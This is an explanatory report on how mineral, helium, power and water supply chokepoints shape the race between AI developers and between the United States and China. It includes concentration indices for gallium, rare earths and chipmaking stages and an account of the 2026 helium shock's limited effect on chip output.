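# How mineral and energy chokepoints shape the race to build frontier AI

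## What is an AI race, and which minerals, power and water does it need?

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence, in which each company or state gains by being ahead and so has a reason to hurry. Frontier AI refers to the most capable models of the day and the work of building their successors. In late 2026 these are large general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, which write software, answer research questions and work through long tasks on a computer. Building them takes chips, factories, power lines, water and metals that few countries refine.

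Compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run their models, connects AI software to metals. Most of it consists of specialized chips in data centers, large buildings full of servers. Training creates a model. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Running a model to answer users is called inference. One answer takes little compute, but a popular model gives millions of answers a day, so a developer short of chips has to choose between building the next model and serving customers of the current one. Both training and inference consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. AI chips, or accelerators, do thousands of these multiplications at once, which makes them faster than ordinary processors by several orders of magnitude, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*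 (2026). They are also the most expensive item in an AI data center.

### Who is racing, and how close they are

American companies race one another, and the United States races China. The ranking of the American companies depends on the test. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, a Google model led in the week of November 16 to 22, 2026 with a rating of 1527. Meta's best model had 1511 and Anthropic's newest had 1503, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. These margins are small. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Google's answer to Anthropic's about 53 times in 100. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on professional tasks from chip design to law in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first.

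China's distance behind the United States is harder to measure. From 2023 to 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to the research group Epoch AI. Then in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked third in the world with a score of 57, against the leader's 60. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed, and quoted an analyst who expected a "code red" at some companies. A week after the release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found a wider gap. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.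 By the autumn *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. The two figures may be compatible, since a few percent on a test can take months to make up. An American lead of some months is a fair summary, and it is short enough for both sides to feel the competition. Both governments voice worries about the risks but keep racing, as the Associated Press reported in September in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026).

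### Pace and pressure

People who say that a race is "heating up" may mean that its pace is rising, so AI capability is advancing faster, or that the pressure is rising, so each racer is pushed harder to give up safety for speed, for instance by cutting tests short before a release. Pace and pressure often rise together, but in a shortage one can rise without the other.

Suppose developer A starts training a new model in January and will finish at the end of March, while its rival B will finish a comparable model at the end of June. A's lead, the gap between the front racer and the next, is three months. A can therefore spend two months on safety tests, release at the end of May and still come first. Now suppose a shortage leaves A with 60 percent of the chips it ordered, while B has all the chips it needs. If training time grows in proportion, A's run takes five months instead of three and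 ends in May. The pace drops, because the world gets its most capable model two months later. But A's lead also shrinks to one month. If A still runs two months of tests, B will finish its model before A releases, so A is under more pressure to cut the tests short.

The result depends on which developers the shortage delays. If it had delayed both by two months, A would have kept its three-month lead and could have spared the time for its tests as easily as before. If it had delayed only B, A would have had extra time. Formal models of races analyze this more carefully and with more than two racers, but this example is enough to show that having fewer chips doesn't necessarily make a race calmer.

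### From the mine to the data center

Companies such as Nvidia design accelerators with specialized software but own no factories for them. Other firms, mostly in Asia, manufacture the chips.

The body of the chip is silicon, which comes from quartz. Smelters heat quartz with carbon in electric furnaces to get silicon metal. Quartz is one of the most common minerals in the earth's crust, and smelters are limited instead by the supply of cheap electricity, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's study of the industry's supply chain. Chemical plants then purify the silicon until fewer than one atom in a billion is an impurity. Crystal growers melt it in crucibles of very pure quartz glass, draw out a single large crystal and saw it into thin discs called wafers.

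AI hardware also needs other metals. Copper forms the wiring inside the chip and most of the wiring outside it. Tungsten makes the vertical contacts to the transistors, tantalum keeps the copper from seeping into the silicon, tin solders components to their boards, and gold coats connectors. The amount of each metal in an AI data center is poorly known. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, notes that data on AI-specific facilities are scarce, so estimates rely on the makeup of standard servers.

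Gallium is recovered as a byproduct of aluminum refining, not mined on its own. It occurs in trace amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminum. When a refinery dissolves bauxite in a caustic solution, a little gallium dissolves too, and resin beads can capture it. The metal is then refined again to high purity, made into compounds such as gallium nitride, and formed into separate wafers, according to *Beyond Rare Earths*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. An accelerator's circuits are made of silicon, and gallium is used mostly in nearby components. These include lasers that send data over optical fiber and power converters, where gallium nitride handles higher voltages and temperatures than silicon, with lower losses. Gallium supply therefore depends on whether aluminum refiners find it worthwhile to install the recovery equipment.

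The wafers go to a chip factory, or fab, where machines build up the circuit layer by layer. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, print a pattern on it with extremely short-wavelength light, etch the pattern into the surface, add new material, and repeat. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that production can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialized chemicals. Fabs also use helium and ultrapure water, though neither ends up in the finished chip. Helium, which conducts heat well and reacts with almost nothing, flows behind the wafer to carry heat away during etching. Ultrapure water rinses the wafer between steps. Tap water would leave salts and particles behind, and a speck too small to see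 can ruin a circuit, so fabs run their own purification plants.

Helium and gallium cost little compared with the finished chip. Akimitsu notes that even a steep rise in gallium's price therefore barely changes what a chip costs, but without gallium, the parts that need it can't be made at any price. Replacing a supplier is also slow. Marciniak observes that a cheap chemical can hold up a factory because it must meet an exacting purity standard and the factory must test a new source at length before using it in production.

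Processors need fast memory close by. Memory makers stack several thin memory chips on top of one another, and a packaging plant mounts these stacks next to the processor on a shared base, with very short, dense connections between them. Packaging used to be a simple last step, but it now helps to determine how fast data move, how hot the device runs and how many usable accelerators the plant produces, since one bad part can spoil a package that holds several expensive good ones. Contract manufacturers put the packages on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks, and network switches connect the racks. Marciniak notes that a shortage of switches, optical parts, power equipment or cooling can delay usable capacity even after the accelerators have arrived.

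Once installed, the accelerator needs electricity for as long as it runs, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Operators can remove the heat by evaporating water, which saves electricity but uses up fresh water, or with dry systems, which save water but use more electricity. A site short of one resource can therefore often use more of the other. Marciniak describes how, in February 2024, a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data center and required the assessment to account for the effect of climate change on the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and announced a new one with air cooling.

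The power supply also depends on mined minerals. Copper is used throughout, some wind turbines contain rare-earth magnets, solar panels contain refined silicon, and grid batteries contain lithium and graphite. Akimitsu argues that moving from coal and gas to renewables shifts dependence from fuel extraction to mineral refining.

### Refiners, straits and queues

A chokepoint is a stage of supply so concentrated and so hard to replace quickly that whoever controls or blocks it can stop what depends on it. A large market share alone does not create one. Marciniak also considers the cost of switching, how long a new supplier takes to qualify, the size of stocks and how long new capacity takes to build. The most useful way to classify blockages between the mine and the data center is by who or what causes them.

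A state can restrict the supply of a material when its industry refines most of it. Gallium is the standard example. Many countries have bauxite, the main source of gallium, so the chokepoint is the processing, which, in Akimitsu's phrase, "was built, not found." A government that controls such a stage uses export controls, which ban a good's export or require a license for it. Licensing lets officials refuse one buyer and supply another, ask who the final user is, and change their decision later.

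A sea route is a different kind of chokepoint, because someone who produces none of the goods can block them. Qatar, a major helium producer, ships the gas through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Tankers carrying liquefied natural gas to power stations in Asia use the same route. Whoever makes the strait unsafe can stop the helium even if Qatar is eager to sell it and fabs are eager to buy it. A closure is also crude, because it holds up cargo for friends and enemies alike. The damage can spread far beyond the goods on board. Akimitsu cites research that traces the surge of inflation in 2021 largely to disruptions at shipping chokepoints.

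Grid connections may be delayed without any rival blocking them. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to connect, up from less than two in 2008, because studies, permits and transmission lines take time. Data centers face similar waits and lengthen them for others. Marciniak writes that, from 2022 on, some housing developers in West London learned they might wait until 2037 for a connection, partly because of data centers along the M4 motorway. A country may have plenty of electricity overall but be unable to deliver it to a particular site. The queue becomes a policy tool when a government decides who connects first. In 2026, Denmark's government proposed replacing first come, first served with a ranking of applicants by their value to society, which could put hospitals, defense and households ahead of large data centers.

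These differences affect leverage, the ability to obtain a concession by threatening to withhold a supply. A refining state can offer to lift its own restriction in return for a concession. A party that closes a strait can likewise offer to reopen it, though the closure also harms third parties, who will want a say in any deal. A five-year wait for a transmission line gives nobody this leverage, because no agreement can deliver the line sooner than engineers can build it.

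### Does scarcity calm a race or feed it?

There are two competing intuitions about how these chokepoints affect the race to build frontier AI. The first is that scarcity slows everyone. If helium or power runs short, there are fewer working chips and less training, so the next dangerous capability arrives later. On this view, a shared weakness might even lead rivals to negotiate, because each has something the other needs.

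Scarcity may speed up an AI race by making each side hurry to secure its share. A ton of gallium that one country stockpiles is a ton its competitor cannot buy. Governments that fear being cut off may stockpile minerals, subsidize refineries at home and treat every purchase by the other side as a threat. Developers who expect fewer chips next year have a reason to train as much as they can this year.

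Marciniak describes both. He argues that a supply shock hurts at once, because qualifying new suppliers takes time, but in the longer run encourages stockpiles, substitutes, subsidies and parallel supply chains. As evidence he points to the public money that the United States, the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have put into chip factories. This spending is suggestive, but governments also subsidize factories to create jobs and win votes, and a new factory in one country does not show that anyone in another cut safety testing.

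The two arguments differ partly because they concern different outcomes. The argument that scarcity slows everyone is mainly about the pace of AI development, and the argument about securing a share is mainly about the pressure to race, so a single shortage could support both. The remaining disputes are over how long the slowdown would last before substitutes arrive, whether the shortage would affect all the racers equally, and whether the holder of a chokepoint would use it to bargain for a slower race or to win a faster one.

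## How concentrated are the minerals behind AI chips and data centers?

According to Akimitsu, China produces 99 percent of the world's newly recovered gallium and processes 93 percent of its graphite and 90 percent of its rare earths, while a single Dutch company makes every machine that prints the most advanced chips. Buyers can replace some of the materials in AI hardware but have no good alternative to others.

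### What each material does and what could replace it

Integrated circuits account for 73 percent of the gallium that American industry uses, and optical devices such as lasers and light detectors account for 26 percent, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) data sheet (Schnebele, 2026). Most of these parts contain either gallium nitride or gallium arsenide. Silicon can replace gallium nitride in a data center's power converters, but it wastes more electricity. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in lasers of certain wavelengths, but many military chips have no effective substitute for gallium arsenide.

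Data centers send data between racks as light pulses through glass fiber. Germanium in the glass helps keep the light inside the fiber's core, and fiber optics is the largest American use of the metal, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). Tolcin lists substitutes for germanium in some electronics and in infrared lenses, but none in fiber. Many of the lasers that send the light, and the detectors that receive it, contain indium phosphide. Most indium goes into the transparent conducting film on flat screens, and *Indium* (Crangle, 2026) describes several alternatives for that film. In a shortage, screen makers could switch to those alternatives and free up indium for lasers.

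Several of these substitutes also depend on China, the largest producer of gallium, germanium and indium. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide, gallium arsenide can replace germanium, and silicon-germanium can replace gallium arsenide in some transistors. Engineers can therefore work around the loss of one of these minerals much more easily than the loss of all three at once.

AI processors have no practical alternative to silicon, which is abundant. The high-purity quartz used to make the crucibles for melting silicon is rarer. Molten silicon slowly dissolves the crucible wall, so impurities in the quartz end up in the silicon crystal. The purest natural quartz comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where nearly water-free molten rock cooled over some 100 million years, according to the American Ceramic Society. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*,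 gives its purity as above 99.999 percent, or fewer than 10 parts of impurity per million. In April 2025 China announced large deposits of its own, with quartz that reached 99.995 to 99.998 percent purity in first tests, or 20 to 50 parts of impurity per million. Factory-grown quartz could replace natural quartz, but it costs too much for most buyers. Only two companies, both at Spruce Pine, can make the premium grades economically and at scale, according to the consultancy CRU in *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic*.

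Tungsten fills the vertical contacts in a chip, but this is a small use. According to *Tungsten* (Saloum, 2026), about 60 percent of American tungsten goes into hard parts for cutting and drilling, where most alternatives only reduce the amount of tungsten needed.

Chipmaking and data centers both use rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals. Fabs use a cerium oxide slurry in some of the steps that polish wafers flat between layers, and toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium oxide, which withstands the corrosive gas. Magnets are the leading use of rare earths worldwide (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths*), and data centers have them in disk drives and some fan and pump motors. Magnets without rare earths exist, but according to Akimitsu, the common ferrite type is roughly a tenth as strong as a neodymium magnet. Yttrium has no direct substitute in most electronic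 uses, and the United States imports all it consumes (Johnston 2026, *Yttrium*). Terbium, which helps magnets keep their strength when hot, is even more exposed, since China supplied all American imports of its compounds and metal from 2021 to 2024 (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths (Heavy)*).

AI needs copper and graphite mostly for its power supply. Aluminum conducts about 60 percent as well as copper and can replace it in overhead lines and heat exchangers. Recycling already meets about a third of world copper use. Buyers switch slowly, though. Analysts long expected a move to aluminum once copper cost three times as much, but Akimitsu notes that the ratio has stayed above 3.5 for most of the past five years without causing that shift. Graphite forms the negative electrode of lithium-ion batteries, which data centers use for backup and grids use for storage. Manufacturers can make graphite from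 petroleum coke instead of mining it, but China makes 91 to 94 percent of battery-grade synthetic graphite, a larger share than it has of mined graphite.

### The concentration index

Economists measure how few suppliers a market has with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each supplier's share of the market and add up the squares. With shares in percent, the result runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny suppliers, to 10,000, when one supplier holds everything. China has 99.0 percent of primary gallium production, Russia 0.7 percent and Japan 0.3 percent, so the index is

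99.0² + 0.7² + 0.3² = 9,801 + 0.49 + 0.09 ≈ 9,802.

Akimitsu's published figure for gallium is 9,804 because it uses unrounded shares. Schnebele's sheet lists the quantities behind them: 900,000 kilograms for China, 6,000 for Russia and 3,000 for Japan. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is 1.02 for gallium. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, equivalent to between five and six equal suppliers.

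Akimitsu applied the index to the whole AI supply chain, with data as of July 2026:

| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Silicon metal | 87% (China) | 7,590 |
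| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu counts small suppliers that a source groups as "other" toward the market total but does not square their combined share, so the figures are lower bounds. The effect is usually small. For example, TSMC's 90 percent share of packaging gives an index of 8,100, which would rise to 8,200 if a single rival held the other 10 percent.

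Akimitsu sorts the figures into four tiers of reliability. A measured figure comes from an official statistic or a primary count, like the USGS country shares for gallium. A derived figure is calculated from measured ones, like the indices for mineral production. A modeled figure comes from a documented estimate, such as an industry body's number for cobalt refining. A proxy stands in for something that is hard to observe, as cloud revenue does for installed compute and traffic through a single service, OpenRouter, does for all use of AI models. The low scores for models and cloud rest on these proxies, which are the weakest data.

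A larger difficulty is that the comparison counts companies at one end of the chain and countries at the other. When Akimitsu counts frontier models by country, the index for models rises to about 5,540, because the United States and China build nearly all of them, though this 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. The three leading cloud companies are all American, so a count by country would put cloud at 3,970 or more. Gallium and the processing of graphite and rare earths still score well above models counted this way, but refined copper scores below them. Counting by country is also more useful for studying supply cuts, because a government can stop all its companies' exports at once. Concentration still rises toward the raw materials, but less steeply than in the headline figures.

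The newest official data support the mineral figures. Saloum reports that China mined 67,000 of the world's 85,000 tons of tungsten in 2025, or 79 percent, and Schnebele (2026), in *Silicon*, puts China's output of silicon metal at 4.0 of 4.6 million tons. Crangle's figures for indium, which Akimitsu did not score, give an index of about 5,100 by the same method. China refines 760 of roughly 1,100 tons, and South Korea is second at 180. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that the top refining country's average share of key energy minerals other than rare earths rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. For rare earths, the top country's share fell slightly as Malaysia and the United States refined more, so the 90 percent figure for China, which dates from 2024, may now be a little too high.

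### From the ground to the refinery

A country could dominate a mineral because it has the ore or because it built the plants that process it. To tell these apart, Akimitsu calculated the index separately for reserves, mining and refining. Reserves are the part of a mineral in the ground that companies can profitably extract with current prices and technology.

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
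|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | no figure |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

The index rises at every step for which a figure exists. China has 32 percent of graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of the world's graphite. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces very little of either. The United States mined 13 percent of the world's rare earths in 2025 and is a net exporter of the mined concentrate, but according to Johnston it still depended on imports for 67 percent of the refined compounds and metals it used. The pattern extends beyond AI materials. In 2023, China was the largest producer of 39 of the 77 mineral commodities covered by USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the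 Mineral Industries* (2026), while its share of reserves ranged from 20 percent for zinc to 52 percent.

Reserve figures are uncertain because unsurveyed deposits don't count as reserves. For graphite, the think tank IISD (2026) uses a world total of 280 million tons, while Akimitsu uses 310 million. Leaving out unnamed countries could also distort the comparison. Saloum assigns about a fifth of tungsten reserves to "other countries", which Akimitsu leaves out of its index. Even if one country held that whole fifth, the reserves index would rise only from 3,064 to about 3,470, still far below the 6,242 for mining. For graphite, cobalt and rare earths, the refining index counts only China's share, so the true rise in concentration from mining to refining is, if anything, larger.

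Gallium is a byproduct, so it has no reserves figure of its own, but it is not scarce. The world's bauxite contains more than a million tons of gallium, and world output in 2025 was about 900 tons. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product between bauxite and aluminum, but recover almost none of the gallium dissolved in it. Kazakhstan stopped producing primary gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016, which Akimitsu attributes to cheaper Chinese metal. China can now make 1,600 tons a year, about 700 tons more than it produced in 2025.

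Growth in demand has not by itself reduced this kind of concentration. According to IISD, China's output of natural graphite rose from 725,000 tons in 2015 to 1.27 million in 2024, while its share of world graphite mining stayed at about 78 percent. Control of one metal can also bring control of others, because smelters that process copper, zinc and lead recover minor metals such as germanium and indium as byproducts. The IEA reports that China's share of world copper smelting capacity grew from around 15 percent in 2005 to 50 percent in 2025.

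Unlike tungsten and rare earths, cobalt is mined mainly in one country and refined mainly in another. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has half of the world's cobalt reserves and mines 73 percent of its cobalt, while China has 1.3 percent of the reserves and refines 79 percent of the metal. A new refinery elsewhere would therefore still need Congolese ore. Akimitsu treats cobalt as the exception because its ore is itself concentrated, but on Akimitsu's index, reserves of tungsten and rare earths are slightly more concentrated than those of cobalt. China has just over half of the reserves of each, so its refineries add to an advantage it already has from geology.

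### Why losing a material matters more than its price

A simple rule shows why even a steep rise in gallium's price barely changes the cost of a chip. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input, and x the amount of it in each unit. The input's cost share, θ, is the part of the cost that goes to it, or px/C. If the price rises by Δp and the manufacturer keeps the same recipe, the cost of the product rises by xΔp. Dividing by C gives

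ΔC/C = (px/C) × (Δp/p) = θ × (Δp/p).

When an input's price rises, the product's cost rises by at most the same percentage multiplied by the input's share of that cost. The increase is smaller if the manufacturer can use less of the input or switch to another.

Suppose, for illustration, that an accelerator with its power and optical parts contains one gram of gallium and costs $5,000 to make. Schnebele puts the average price of US gallium imports in 2025 at $580 per kilogram, so the gram costs 58 cents, or about 0.012 percent of the total. The IEA reports that gallium costs around five times as much in Europe as in China. A fivefold price rise would add $2.32 to the cost of the accelerator, or less than 0.05 percent. A hundredfold rise would add about $57, a little over 1 percent. But if the gram is unavailable, the accelerator can't be finished until it arrives, so losing the supply of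 gallium is a far greater danger than paying more for it.

The IEA's estimates for cars fit the same rule. It calculates that tripling rare-earth prices, a 200 percent rise, would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a car, which implies that rare earths make up 0.05 percent of that cost. In October 2025 China announced wider controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year. The IEA estimated that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

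Mineral prices matter more for power equipment. Copper makes up 10 to 15 percent of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA. Its average price more than doubled from about $6,175 a ton in 2020 to $13,070 in the first half of 2026. Another doubling is plausible and would make the equipment 10 to 15 percent more expensive. Electricity is the largest operating cost of running a model, though servers cost much more than the electricity they use over their lifetime.

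### Who can deny what to whom

The United States and its partners control the chokepoints in chipmaking. The Netherlands can withhold ASML's scanners, and Taiwan can withhold packaging and 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips. The only makers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Nvidia, an American company, supplies about 86 percent of accelerators, and the quartz for the best crucibles comes from North Carolina. Together these suppliers could keep China from buying advanced chips or the means to make them. No single government controls them all, so the United States needs its partners' cooperation for a full embargo. American developers are vulnerable too, because most of their processors come from Taiwan.

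China's strength is in refined materials, including gallium, graphite, rare earths, silicon metal, tungsten, cobalt and indium. The Chinese government licenses their export and could refuse licenses for shipments to fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and to manufacturers of magnets, batteries and power equipment. China is also vulnerable further up the supply chain. It is the world's largest importer of tungsten concentrate, and its cobalt refineries need ore from Congo. Congo's new export quota helped raise cobalt prices by around 130 percent, according to the IEA.

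Withholding a material can stop existing production, while withholding a machine mainly prevents expansion. If the Netherlands stops selling lithography scanners, Chinese fabs can keep using the ones they have for as long as they can maintain them, but they cannot expand at the leading edge. If China stops selling gallium, factories elsewhere have to stop making the parts that need it once their stocks run out.

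Metals are also harder to keep from one country, because other buyers can resell them. China supplied only 18 percent of American imports of gallium metal from 2021 to 2024, while Canada, Japan and Germany together supplied 66 percent. China makes almost all primary gallium, so much of the metal from those three countries probably originated in China. American imports more than doubled in 2025, even though China banned sales to the United States until November. Cutting exports to every country would be harder to evade, but it would also hurt countries China has no dispute with.

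An embargo on chips and chipmaking machines slows Chinese developers and so tends to lengthen the American lead. A general cut in gallium or rare earth supplies would slow the factories that supply American developers. To the extent that Chinese developers can rely on parts made in China, this would shorten the American lead and leave American developers less time for safety tests.

### Substitutes, purity and stocks

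The concentration index depends only on market shares, so a high score can overstate the danger when buyers have alternatives. Cobalt refining scores 6,241, but data centers can install batteries with lithium iron phosphate electrodes, which contain no cobalt. These batteries grew from about 10 percent of the electric-vehicle market in 2020 to more than 55 percent in 2025. More often, manufacturers keep the material and use less of it. Rare-earth use per unit of product is nearly 30 percent below its 2010 level, and the US Department of Energy estimates that doubling the price would reduce the heavy rare earth content of certain magnets by about 43 percent, according to Akimitsu.

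The index can also understate the danger because it counts grades of material that fabs can't use. The United States has plants that make polysilicon, the highly purified silicon used to make wafers. In late 2024 one of them announced that it would stop production after failing to meet its customer's standards for quality and volume. One company in New York refines gallium to high purity, but it starts from scrap and imported low-purity metal. According to the IEA, only one or two specialized companies supply the equipment for the purest grades. Some materials have no sound index because production data are missing. Most germanium producers don't publish their output, and there are no world production figures for high-purity quartz. The absence of these materials from a ranking of chokepoints doesn't mean that their supply is safe.

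Stocks determine how long a buyer can last if supply is cut off. American companies that use gallium had 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025 and consume about 19,000 a year, so they had enough for roughly nine weeks. A full year's supply would cost only about $11 million at the 2025 import price. For 11 high-risk materials, the IEA estimates that stockpiling would cost the countries outside the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year in total. But Russia and Japan, the only producers of primary gallium besides China, together make 9,000 kilograms a year, less than half of what the United States consumes, so a country that wants a large stockpile has to build it while China is still selling.

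## How soon does a cut in mineral supply slow the making of AI chips?

American companies that use gallium hold about nine weeks' supply, but that figure assumes that no more gallium arrives. Most supply cuts are partial. The stock then has to cover only the gap between what a factory uses each day and what suppliers still deliver. Time to shortage, the number of days before the stock runs out, is

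T = S / (u − d),

where S is the stock, u is daily use and d is daily deliveries.

A factory that holds a 60-day stock of a mineral and loses 30 percent of its deliveries has enough for 200 days, because it draws only 0.3 of a day's use from the stock each day (60 / 0.3 = 200). If it also starts recycling and cuts its use by a fifth, it needs 0.8 of a day's normal use and receives 0.7, so the stock lasts 60 / 0.1 = 600 days. A factory with the same stock that loses 88 percent of its deliveries and finds no other seller runs out in 60 / 0.88, or about 68 days.

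After a 30 percent loss of supply, recycling triples how long the stock lasts because it closes two thirds of the gap between deliveries and use. After an 88 percent loss, the same saving would extend the stock only from 68 days to 88, so the factory would need a new supplier to raise d. Once deliveries match use again, the stock never runs out.

AI chip output doesn't always fall when one factory runs out of a material, because the scarcest input limits production. In 2025 advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processors, limited AI chip production, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A fab that made somewhat fewer processors that year might not have reduced the number of finished accelerators.

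### The helium shock of 2026

Helium prices tripled after the Iran war began in 2026, according to *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Chip factories use helium to carry heat away from the wafer during etching. They also use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers, because its tiny atoms slip through gaps that hold back most gases. In the same article, Surya Iyer, president of the Minnesota chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, estimates that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a chip factory use helium, over hundreds of steps. Neon could do some of the cooling, but it might cost 10,000 times as much, the physicist Moses Chan estimates in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

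The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28. On March 2, after Iranian drone attacks, Qatar's state gas company stopped production at Ras Laffan, the world's largest plant for liquefied natural gas. Two days later it declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control keep it from honoring its contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Producers extract helium from natural gas, so helium production stopped too. More strikes on March 18 and 19 cut Qatar's annual helium exports by 14 percent and did damage that will take years to repair. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for virtually all of Qatar's helium. Qatar's share of world helium supply is around 30 percent according to Petroni and Orru's June newswire story, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, and 33 percent according to Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium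 disconnect update* (2026).

The closed strait and the idle plant reduced supply far more than the lasting damage did. The damage removed 14 percent of a 30 percent share, or about 4 percent of world supply, and the rest could return once the plant restarts and ships can pass. Recovery has been slow. *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (The National, 2026) reports that in late September Qatar extended its force majeure on gas into November and early December. *Qatar is ramping up liquefied natural gas exports as prices surge* (Sergie, 2026) reports that at least 20 Qatari gas shipments nevertheless passed through the strait between early September and October 20. By then helium production had also partly resumed, but traffic through the strait was still far below its prewar level.

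Stocks at sea are less useful than stocks on land. Shippers move helium as a very cold liquid, which slowly warms and boils off. Kara (2026), in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*, describes containers that waited so long at the strait that their safety valves vented the gas before it could reach Asia.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, appeared to be in the worst position. It bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). The Indian news site Firstpost reported in April that Taiwan got about 30 percent of its helium from Qatar and another 30 percent from the United States. Because Hsiao's figure covers all rare gases, Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium may be lower than 88 percent.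 South Korea took 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar in 2025, and its chipmakers held roughly six months of stock, according to a Korean newspaper report that the market research firm TrendForce summarized.

The rule gives rough dates for these countries. TSMC held a little more than two months of helium, according to a Taiwanese report that TrendForce relayed. If it lost 88 percent of its deliveries on March 2 and replaced none of them, a 60-day stock would have run out around May 9. The South Korean companies, with a 65 percent loss and 180 days of stock, would have run out in early December. Firstpost's lower estimate of their stock, four months, would move that date to early September. Samsung has a system that captures and purifies used helium. Installing it on every line could cut the company's use by about 18.6 percent, which would make its stock last about 13 months instead of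 nine.

Both countries bought helium elsewhere before their tanks ran dry. By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were buying more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). American helium exports rose 70 percent after the war began, 财联社 reported in October. Part of the extra gas came from storage. Gas companies keep helium in salt caverns in Texas, Germany and Russia, and an analyst at the credit rating firm Moody's told Petroni and Orru that the caverns held more than a year of the chip industry's consumption. TSMC also needed less new helium than its size suggests, since its leading fabs recover 80 to 90 percent of what they use. Raising recovery from 80 to 90 percent halves the amount a fab has to buy.

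Governments meanwhile tried to secure their own helium supply. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April. China banned exports with immediate effect on July 10 (Xinhua, *China imposes temporary export ban on helium*, 2026). Trivium China's *China bans helium exports to protect domestic supply* (2026) reports that the notice set no end date and that China imports more than 85 percent of its helium. The commerce ministry said at a press conference that the ban was meant to protect domestic supply (MOFCOM, 2026). This is plausible, since a country that imports most of its helium can put little pressure on others by withholding exports.

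The United States added helium to its list of critical materials on October 23, which makes more federal financing available to producers and brings closer monitoring. It owned a helium stockpile in Texas until 2024, when it completed a sale that Congress ordered in 2013 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). The US Geological Survey dropped helium from its own list of critical minerals after 2018 because it considered the domestic supply secure. In October an Energy Department official told St. John that helium "could be a single point of failure."

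### What happened to chip output

Chip factories kept running. Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson, who had predicted in March that the shortage would have little effect, found no measurable change in the industry's sales or production. In June TSMC said it expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported none. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reports that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions as of the end of July. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, had not heard of any company closing a plant, Marketplace reported on November 6.

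These sources all have limits, since companies like to reassure their customers and Hayes studies chemistry, not the chip industry. But a large fab would struggle to hide a long closure from customers waiting for its chips, and the reports are consistent over eight months.

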